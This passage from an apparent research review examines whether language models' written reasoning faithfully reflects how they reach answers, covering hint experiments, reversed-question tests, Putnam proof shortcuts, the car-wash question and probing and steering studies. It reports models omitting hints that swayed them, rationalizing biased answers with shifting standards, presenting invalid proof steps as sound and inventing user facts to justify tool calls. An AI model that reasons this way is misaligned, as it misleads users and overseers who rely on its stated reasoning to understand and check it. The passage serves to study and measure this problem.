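They also suggest that models leave hints out because models learn to write things that help them reach an answer, such as an intermediate result or a recalled fact, and mentioning a hint usually does not help. When it does, models seem more likely to mention it. For example, a model that is about to change course might write that the professor suggested B, because this gives it a reason to reconsider. A commenter on the post was not fully convinced, arguing that in unfaithful cases what sounds plausible differs from what is likely to be productive, and models generally write what sounds plausible.

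The gradual increase is weaker evidence against an early decision than it first appears. A lawyer knows from her first sentence which verdict she wants, but the jury's confidence in it may still grow gradually as she speaks. The model without the hint is like the jury. Its answers measure how persuasive the text has become, not whether the model that wrote the text had already decided.

Some increase would occur even without a hint, since a text that ends in B usually makes B more likely as it goes on. The medical study used the same method on 40 texts that never mentioned the cue. When the cue was fabricated evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text. When the cue was a bare assertion, it reached 50% almost three quarters of the way through. The researchers had no comparable texts written without a cue, so they could not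 tell whether the later rise came from the assertion or from the ordinary tendency to settle on an answer late.

The curve for recovering the hint in Qwen also doesn't distinguish a plan held throughout the reasoning from nudging. Accuracy is near chance in the middle of the reasoning, but both explanations require the hint to have some influence there. A probe can miss that influence because it reads the activations at only one token, while the model can attend to the hint, or to anything it computed from the hint, whenever it writes a new token.

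A better test is to run the same hinted prompt many times and compare the answers. The activations before the first token of reasoning depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. If 60 runs end in B and 40 in A, nothing in those activations can distinguish the two groups. The model may lean toward B before it starts reasoning, but it cannot have settled on B. If the model decides early, almost all runs should end in the same answer, whereas if the hint only nudges it, the answers can be mixed.

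Mirtaheri and Belkin's single runs cannot show which of these is true. Bogdan and colleagues cite a finding by Chua and Evans that hints changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions only 4% to 15% of the time. This suggests that hints are often weak, but they may still completely determine the answer on a few questions. Checking this requires breaking down the results by question.

Getting B nearly every time would not prove an early decision, because many nudges toward B could produce the same result. To tell the two apart on those prompts, an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by blocking the model's access to the hint after the first few sentences. If the model had already chosen B, it should usually still end there, but if the hint works by continual nudging, B should become less common. The experimenter could also leave the hint in place and replace the internal representation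 of B with that of C just before the reasoning starts. A model that picks its answer early should then produce reasoning for C. If it returned to B, the hint would still be influencing the answer during the reasoning.

Some types of hint may affect the answer directly, and others through the reasoning text. Zaman and Srivastava found that a metadata tag mostly affected the answer directly. Black squares marking the favored option, as they had marked the correct options in the worked examples, mostly affected it through the text. The tag therefore looks more like an answer chosen in advance, and the squares more like a hint nudging the reasoning, although a model that chose its answer early could also write persuasive steps.

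### Whether silence makes reasoning unfaithful

Measuring faithfulness by acknowledgement rate counts a text as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that such a text can still reflect much of how the model reached its answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which left the hint out in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Among other tests, they then replaced these texts with an ellipsis, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The texts therefore sometimes affected the answer, but a text can do that and still hide where the answer came from, as in the small models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied.

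Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that much of the silence comes from compression. A model has limited space, so it may leave the hint out of one text and include it in another. They ran each hinted question 128 times and, among the runs in which the model chose the hinted option, calculated the probability that at least one of *k* texts would acknowledge the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

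Here *n* is the number of runs that ended in the hinted option, *c* is how many of those acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the result for Gemma-3-4B was close to 0.9 with 16 texts. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the result's steady rise with *k* as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful.

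The measure rises with *k* for almost any model that acknowledges the hint only some of the time. If a model had a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint in each independent run, the probability of at least one acknowledgement in 16 runs would be 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Yet a user who reads a single response would have a 90% chance of not learning about the hint. Extra runs also don't give the model more space in any one response, so they test compression only indirectly.

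For metadata tags and black squares, the curves stayed almost flat in the small models. This difference between hints is informative, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but it does not support their general conclusion. By their reasoning, more runs should reveal an acknowledgement if the text was merely incomplete, yet the small models almost never produced one on these hints.

Their judge model was also unreliable at detecting acknowledgements, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the ellipsis test on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings did not change.

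*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that listing everything that influences an answer would take an enormous number of words and that people do not expect explanations of human decisions to be that thorough. This is a good reason not to demand a complete list, but a paired experiment tests only one influence. Barez and colleagues accept that such experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

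The two sides might agree on a more practical test of whether the text lets a reader predict what the model would do without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a text that doesn't mention the hint can still contain enough detail for a reader to reproduce the model's answer. But a one-sided argument for B easily meets that condition. It would fail the stricter test if it led readers to expect B from the unhinted prompt too, when the model actually answers A. A text could pass without naming the professor if, for example, it made clear that the case for B was weak and that the model would otherwise have preferred A.

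Mirtaheri and Belkin gave GPT-5-nano almost exactly this task. It had the text, the hint and a description of how the hint worked, but the late probes still did better. So these models' activations contained some information about what the answer would have been without the hint, and GPT-5-nano could not recover that information from the text.

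## Testing for rationalization when no hint was planted

A hint experiment works because the experimenter knows the suspected cause and can delete it from the prompt. In ordinary use, nobody has planted a cause. If a model is biased toward the word "yes" and then produces reasons for it, there is no obvious way to remove that bias by editing the prompt, so the experimenter has nothing to compare the answer with.

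Researchers can test for rationalization without knowing what influenced a model's answer by reversing the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. A model that regularly gives the same answer to both is probably responding to something other than the facts, even if nobody knows what it is.

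### Reversed questions

The 4,834 pairs covered 29 kinds of comparison, including the latitudes of places, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. The researchers chose fairly obscure items with fairly close values, so that models would often be unsure. Each model reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
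- Across all questions of that type, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from the expected 50%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

Let y₁ be the share of yes answers when yes is correct, and y₂ the share when no is correct. The accuracies are y₁ and 1 − y₂, so for a model that leans toward yes:

difference in accuracy = y₁ − (1 − y₂) = y₁ + y₂ − 1

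This reaches 0.5 when 15 of the 20 answers are yes. A pair can therefore count as unfaithful when the model answers yes ten times out of ten on one question and five times out of ten on the other.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. The same comparison gives yes when the question is reversed, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that places on different continents cannot be south of each other in any meaningful sense.

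The continent rule is odd, but applying it to both questions would at least be consistent, since the answer would be "no" each time. Gemini used it only where the hemisphere rule would have led to "yes".

The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
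| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.04% is just two pairs. It is this low partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer with the smaller budget. It did so at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. When given the larger budget, the model sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no where it had previously said that it lacked the information.

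### Noise, ambiguity and recall

With thousands of pairs and only 20 answers for each, some pairs will meet the conditions by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues took the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs and collected 100 answers to each question in those pairs. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the conditions, so luck probably explains some of the cases but not most. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, made little difference for GPT-4o-mini.

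Ambiguous questions are a more serious problem. One published example asks whether the city of Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad, but sources put Mérida's area at either 27 or 59 square kilometers. The researchers used an AI filter to remove questions like this, and a human annotator judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous. They point out that this is far below the worst models' rates, but it is above the best models' rates. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.37% amounts to about 18 pairs, while 2% of the whole set is nearly 100, so ambiguity could in principle account for all of DeepSeek-R1's cases.

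Two other controls show a similar split. When the researchers compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude, and vice versa, GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9%, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell to zero. When they allowed "N/A" as an answer, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only slightly, from 13.49% to 12.81%, while ChatGPT-4o's fell from 0.49% to 0.06%. The pattern is therefore well established in the weaker models but much less so in the stronger ones.

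A change of wording might also change which facts a model recalls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered yes in 25 of 25 runs when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question (e.g. 1990) and after 1999 for the second (e.g. 2013). The model could not reliably recall the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. When the researchers asked for it directly, five runs with extended thinking gave years from 1987 to 2013, two before 1999 and three after. If the model had picked a date this way for each comparison, it would have answered no about as often as yes, so something in the question must have influenced the date.

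The researchers also argue that recall can't explain pairs in which the model cites the same facts but changes its argument. An AI judge classified a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs this way. But the judge agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance about when an argument had changed, so the film dates are firmer evidence.

The rates in the table also include "answer flipping", another common pattern, in which a model reasons in the same way for both questions but fails to reverse its final yes or no. This is not rationalization, because steps that point to the opposite answer do not justify the answer given. The judge found answer flipping in 94% of the unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 69% of those from GPT-4o-mini, although human annotators had marked only about half of the cases it identified.

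A model may also lean toward "no" because it requires strong evidence before saying "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates this from a preference for the word "no" by reversing what the two words stand for. If τ is the evidence a model requires and b is its preference for the word "no", the measured threshold is τ + b with the usual coding and τ − b with the reversed coding. Half the sum of the two thresholds is then τ, and half their difference is b. The word preference explained nearly all of the caution in four of the 16 models, while the other twelve were still cautious once it was removed.

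A cautious model could reasonably answer no to both questions when it is unsure. But it should then say in its reasoning that it can't tell, and Gemini argued confidently both times. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's leaning depends on the type of question, which a single level of caution doesn't explain. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that read the model's activations before the reasoning began predicted about two thirds of the variation in these leanings, but the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

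### Shortcuts in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for *unfaithful illogical shortcuts*, in which a model uses a clearly invalid step to reach its answer without mentioning the problem. They used 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They examined only solutions with correct final answers, to avoid counting ordinary mistakes. An AI judge answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and a researcher checked every response it flagged.

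One problem is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote "After careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that no solutions exist for any n of 2 or more. The conclusion is correct and has a fairly short proof using divisibility by 2 and 3, but the model didn't give one.

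Confirmed shortcuts appeared in 18.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct solutions without extended thinking and 4.4% with it. The rates were 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.2% for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. These percentages are based on few cases (13 solutions for the highest and two for the lowest), but all three developers' reasoning models had lower rates than their non-reasoning models.

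A model might use shortcuts because it remembers the answer from its training data, which would make its solution post-hoc reasoning. To test this, the researchers used problems from the 2024 exam, held after the models' training data ended, and still found shortcuts. They also took problems where Claude had used a shortcut and ran each one twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained shortcuts, and five of those had the right answer. Eight of the nine solutions without shortcuts were right. If Claude had known the answers in advance, the solutions with shortcuts should have been right more often.

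Many of these shortcuts may therefore be closer to bullshitting, as in the cosine problem without a hint, than to rationalization of a known answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a clear example of guessing in competition mathematics. The model's reasoning did not raise the probability of the correct answer, 80, until the model guessed that number at the end. The *miracle steps* that *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tries to eliminate look more like cases where the model already knew the answer. In one case, a model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827 and then wrote the correct value, x = 73.

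It is also unclear whether a model notices the flaw as it writes. In separate chats, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking judged 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcut steps to be invalid, compared with roughly 7% of its other steps. So it can usually recognize the flaw when asked to look for one, but this doesn't show that it recognized the flaw while solving the problem.

### Later models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models, contrary to some earlier work. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 tests of cognitive bias and found no evidence that the reasoning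 models were less biased. That result concerns only the answers, so the reasoning models' explanations could still reveal their biases more often.

*DERELAB* (2026) used another kind of reversal, switching the order of two questions. Six open models, including several from the Gemma 4 family, received new information about a conclusion, then answered whether the conclusion still held and whether the information had strengthened or weakened it. When the strengthened-or-weakened question came first, most models' accuracy on it changed, and it dropped in those that had seemed best at recognizing weakening information. A model that has just answered that the conclusion no longer holds can correctly answer "weakened" by staying consistent with its first answer, without assessing the evidence.

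Reversing a question can reveal an inconsistency without identifying its cause. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for causes. One AI model reads a sample of loan applications, résumés or university applications and proposes features that might influence decisions. Other models then write versions of each application with and without a feature. The search reports a feature if it has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

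Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application stated a minority religious affiliation, across 2,500 applications. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one and described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, then approved the other and said good credit outweighed the ratio. The model saw each version only once, so this reversal could be chance, but the overall shift is too consistent to be chance.

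This approach makes paired prompts usable without a planted hint, though it can only find causes that the first model proposes. QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, had as many unmentioned biases in loan decisions as a comparable model without that training, which suggests that such training doesn't remove the problem.

### The car-wash question

Some default answers are simple enough to study without a reversed question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo ran the test 210 times, using five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question), with the model's thinking mode on and off. One of the system prompts stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway. The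 model recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and made no recommendation in the other six.

Jo nearly reached the wrong conclusion about whether thinking helps. In the first runs, which had a 1,024-token limit, thinking seemed to reduce the share of walking answers to between 45% and 95%, depending on the system prompt. But 31 of the 35 thinking runs that gave no recommendation had run out of tokens before they finished thinking. With a 4,096-token limit, the range rose to between 85% and 100%, about the same as without thinking.

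Jo then used an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, to test whether the answer was readable before the model wrote it. Unlike a probe, the oracle needs no training on the particular task. Jo applied it to activations from just before the recommendation in 22 of the runs and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of them (68%), compared with 17% for activations from unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy and recipes.

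The oracle was very sensitive to how the question was worded. As a check, Jo gave it activations from text that included the start of the written recommendation to walk. The oracle identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases with the question above, but in only two when Jo asked "What answer is this model going to give?" The oracle's failure to find an answer therefore means little unless the same wording has passed such a check.

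The oracle also failed to distinguish the two outcomes. It answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking and for five of the six that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. That is possible, but the oracle may have been responding to the topic of a short trip. Unrelated prompts don't control for the topic, but prompts about short trips for which the model reliably recommends driving would. If the activations did represent "walk" just before the model wrote "drive", that representation did not determine the answer.

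Jo calls these results preliminary. They come from one model, one question and one layer. The runs were not chosen at random, and the signal did not strengthen significantly as the recommendation approached. The behavioral result, 194 out of 210, is much firmer.

### Rationalization or plain error?

Jo says the reasoning in these runs was often sound in isolation. In one run, the model considered walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, and moved on. The model may have been arguing for an answer it had already chosen, or it may have missed why the car's location mattered.

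*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) favors the second reading and calls the failure salience bias, meaning that an explicit detail, the short distance, crowds out an unstated requirement. The best evidence for it comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in seven open models and measured the preference for walking as the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. A model that understood the requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the results were close to:

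preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop + δ

Here δ is roughly constant and negative for each model. The need to bring the car pushed every model toward driving, but at short distances it didn't outweigh the preference for walking. The six models that failed at 100 meters switched to driving at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

If distance drives the answer, a model that recommends walking because the car wash is only 100 meters away is faithfully reporting its reason, even though the reason is bad. Gemini's remarks about continents, by contrast, don't explain why it applied that rule to only one of the two questions. The car-wash answer therefore looks more like an error than a rationalization. This inference isn't certain, because Li and colleagues measured the preference without letting the models reason first.

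The failure also depends heavily on the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when the prompt contained only a template for structuring the answer, but failed in all 20 runs when the same template was part of a longer prompt from a real product. With a similar template, Qwen3-8B still recommended walking every time. Sonnet can evidently use the missing fact, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its failures, but these results can't distinguish rationalization from a lapse of attention.

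Researchers could help settle this by varying the distance and recording the reasons the model gives. Suppose a model recommends driving to a car wash 10 kilometers away, partly because the car has to be there, but never mentions this when the car wash is 100 meters away. It would be using the fact only when it supported the preferred answer. Neither Jo nor Li and colleagues report such a comparison.

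Correct answers can also come from a default. Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the requirement applied, but after the edit it still acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of runs. Telling four of the models to think step by step barely changed how well their choices tracked the requirement.

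### Do the standards stay the same?

The river, loan and proof examples suggest a common test. A step in an argument usually relies on a standard, such as a rule for comparing places or a threshold for acceptable debt. That standard should stay the same when the favored answer changes but the evidence does not. A model that changes its standard to suit the answer is probably rationalizing.

The earlier test for calculations checked whether a value depends on the inputs named in the text or on the supplied answer. This criterion extends that test to cases where there is no exact value to check. It also allows working backward from a theorem, because the rules for a valid step don't depend on which theorem is the goal.

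Some studies already measure something close to this. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models compare a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau with an AI-written version, then swapped the authorship labels. One model first dismissed the AI version's mentions of shuttles and space stations, then praised them as "realistic details" when the label credited a human. It first treated Queneau's invented words as a sign of creativity, then as a distraction. Both times the model judged how well the vocabulary suited the genre, but it changed what counted as suitable.

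In the mathematical shortcuts, Claude accepted one failed example as proof when it was writing and needed a conclusion, but it usually rejected such steps when asked to evaluate them.

Training can also determine which answer a model favors. Howe and Carroll found that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning when the behavior it rewarded conflicts with later instructions. Models trained to prefer either risky or safe options found ways to justify their preference. Comparing the standards that two models with opposite preferences apply to the same choice would test the criterion without changing the prompt.

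A single pair of responses is weak evidence, because models vary their arguments from run to run. When comparing two California ZIP codes, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes cited a rule about their order. For one question it said twice that ZIP codes increase from west to east, and for the reversed question it said three times that they increase from east to west, so the rule supported a yes each time. If the model had picked a direction at random each time, all five would have supported yes with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. That is not very surprising for an example selected from thousands of pairs. A proper test would compare the change in standards between the two questions with the variation across many runs of the same question.

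A model can also pass the test by consistently applying a bad rule, such as recommending walking whenever a destination is close, whether or not the user needs to bring a car. It can also pass if the bias changes the final answer but not the steps, as in answer flipping. Finally, the test requires two cases in which the relevant evidence is the same but the favored answer differs. Reversed questions provide such cases for facts about rivers and films, but most requests to a model have no obvious reverse.

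## Reading and steering the answer before the reasoning starts

Unlike question reversal, which requires a question that has a reverse, probing can be used on any prompt. An experimenter reads the activations at the last token before the reasoning and tries to predict the model's conclusion from them. A successful prediction suggests that the model had something like an answer before it wrote any argument for one. Steering can then test whether that early signal influences the conclusion.

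### Predicting the answer at the colon

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about an athlete was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a few premises about the order of some objects. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended in "Let's think step by step:". The researchers randomized the order of options A and B so that a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

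Their probe is very simple. Let x be the residual stream at the final colon in a given layer. They sorted 500 training questions by the model's eventual answer, averaged x within each group, and subtracted:

w = (average x when the model ends in "yes") − (average x when it ends in "no")

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between its x and w:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

A higher score means that the activations point more toward "yes". The table gives the AUC on 500 further questions, using the best layer for each model and task:

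| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgments | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on logical deduction to how much the models need their reasoning on that task. Writing out the steps raised accuracy there by about 10 percentage points on average, more than on any other task, so the models probably work out many of those answers as they write.

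Their accuracy figures support this only in part. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports (about 9 points), where most of the probes did well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65% to 90%, and its answers were also the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B was right about 62% of the time with or without reasoning. The probe may have scored low on this model only because many of its answers were close to guesses, which no probe could predict.

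The probe may also be detecting something more general than an answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that w represents a concept such as "implausible" or "impossible", which determines the answer once the question is known. When they checked which output words w most promotes, they found "impossible" for anachronisms, although many of the words for Gemma 2 2B were unrelated fragments such as "awtextra". If this interpretation is right, the near-perfect scores are less surprising, because a model that has processed a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima would already represent that something is wrong with it.

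A 2026 workshop paper, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar signal earlier in the process, while models are still reading the question. In models from three families, the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it encode how correct that option seems. Steering along this "correctness direction" made the models invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics, consistent with the general pattern across tasks in the table.

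### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + αw

They used only questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the wrong answer, increasing the size of α in steps of 2 up to 20. Most of these series ended early because the models stopped producing readable answers when pushed hard.

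A large enough push in any direction can ruin a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing between two options would change its answer about half the time. The control was to push equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. These pushes changed many answers, at a rate that generally leveled off near 50%, but steering along w changed more for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the largest model of each family, mainly because random pushes disturbed those models less.

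In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they have written, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to right answers.

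### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues asked a judge model, GPT-5-mini, two questions about the reasoning. Did it contain a false statement, and did the answer follow from what it said? The two judgments give four categories:

| | The answer follows | The answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every premise is true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
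| Some premise is false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one logic question, Mya finished below Ada in a golf tournament, and Mel finished above Ada. Steered toward "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that since Mel finished above Ada, Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. This is *confabulation*, because the false step supports the answer. In an example of *non-entailment*, the question described a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit. Steered toward "no", Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

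Confabulation looks like backward planning toward the imposed answer. Cox and colleagues argue that a model whose reasoning had collapsed would not pick the one false premise that makes the answer follow. This is a good argument about the confabulated cases, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, the judge labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and 5 as sound. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, so many of the changed answers probably came from damaged reasoning. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since the judge repeated its label on a second reading in 81.5% of cases.

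Non-entailment seems to show steering changing the answer without going through the written reasoning, since the limes argument supports "yes". But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may simply have made the wrong option more likely at that moment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. Their experiment mixes two of the effects defined earlier, the shaping effect and the bypass effect, and this change would come closer to isolating the shaping effect. Non-entailment is also a poor example of rationalization because, like the answer flipping that Arcuschin and colleagues found, it leaves the answer without any supporting argument.

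The experiment was almost bound to produce bad arguments because it only steered models from right answers to wrong ones, and any argument for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a faulty inference. If it had steered models from wrong answers to right ones, they could have written true premises and valid inferences, and the reasoning would have been just as post hoc. False premises therefore make an imposed answer easier to notice, but they won't always be present.

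### Deciding to use a tool

Reasoning models often have to decide whether to call a *tool*, an outside function such as a calculator or search engine. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this decision in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their main benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that no available tool can help. They built a second set of requests from the BFCL benchmark, some with a suitable tool and some without.

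A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would end up calling a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. When the probe was placed later, the AUC was lower at about the 5% point of the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the model's decision, and the agreement figure does not distinguish between the two.

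Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with a difference of averages, as in the yes-or-no experiments, but applied it while the model read the prompt as well as while it wrote. They tried 100 new requests in each direction. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the decision:

| Model and benchmark | Call removed | Call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
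| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Reasoning did not make Qwen3-4B more resistant to the push, which reversed fewer decisions (18% to 29%) when thinking mode was off. This may be because the push acts at every token, so a longer text gives it more chances to change the decision.

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false in an unrelated logic task. It reversed no decisions in any model or benchmark. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to tool use, especially for removed calls, since steering that merely garbled the output should have removed some of them. These results also weaken the conclusion, drawn from GPT-OSS-20B, that reasoning models resist steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer that model because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token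 through only some of its subnetworks, and they thought it needed a different steering technique.

In the main example, a user types "play baby Shark" and the only available function sets the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it had no way to play audio. When steered toward a call, it again wrote that the function didn't match the request, but added that the user might be asking for the song through the volume function, and set the volume to 100.

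Two judge models compared the steered and unsteered responses. When steering made Qwen3-4B add a tool call on When2Call, the judges agreed on a label in 58 cases. In 53 of them the model had invented facts, default values or intentions for the user, and in the other five it had acknowledged a constraint and dismissed it. When steering removed a call, the judges agreed on a label in 27 cases, and in 18 of them the main change was that the model hedged and re-evaluated more. One user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe predicted with near certainty that the model would search for one. Under steering, the model expressed doubt about whether the function needed a state as well as a city, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked for more information.

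The task probably explains much of the difference. A model that had declined to call a tool usually had a reason, such as a missing tool or missing details, so it could hardly justify the call without inventing something. To justify not calling, it only had to find a doubt. The 53 inventions therefore show what the model writes when it has no honest case to make, but they are little evidence of how often it would ignore an honest case.

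Steering left some decisions unchanged. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model wrote more than three times as much as it had without steering, including text about whether the function accepted states as well as cities, but it reached the same decision.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered a related choice, which tool to call, and switched the model to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs across eight models. To check whether steering merely raised the score of the tool's name at the output, it compared the steering direction at each layer with one built from the output weights of the tools' names. It concluded that the models make part of the choice before the output layer.

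### What an early reading may pick up instead

A probe that predicts a tool call might be detecting that the task is too hard for the model without a tool, rather than that the model has decided to call one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task if it had no tool. Across six models, probes on activations from before the first output token reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. The models often did not act on this information. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks chosen to be easy without tools.

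Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured whether four models needed a tool and, separately, whether they called it. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Need and use did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model. Probes could often read both, but the two directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, just before the model acts. A model can therefore represent that it needs a tool without being about to call one.

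Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probe on what the model did, so it does not simply detect whether a tool is needed. It could still rely on obvious features of the prompt. For example, some requests in When2Call come with no tools, and a probe that detected only this would get those cases right.

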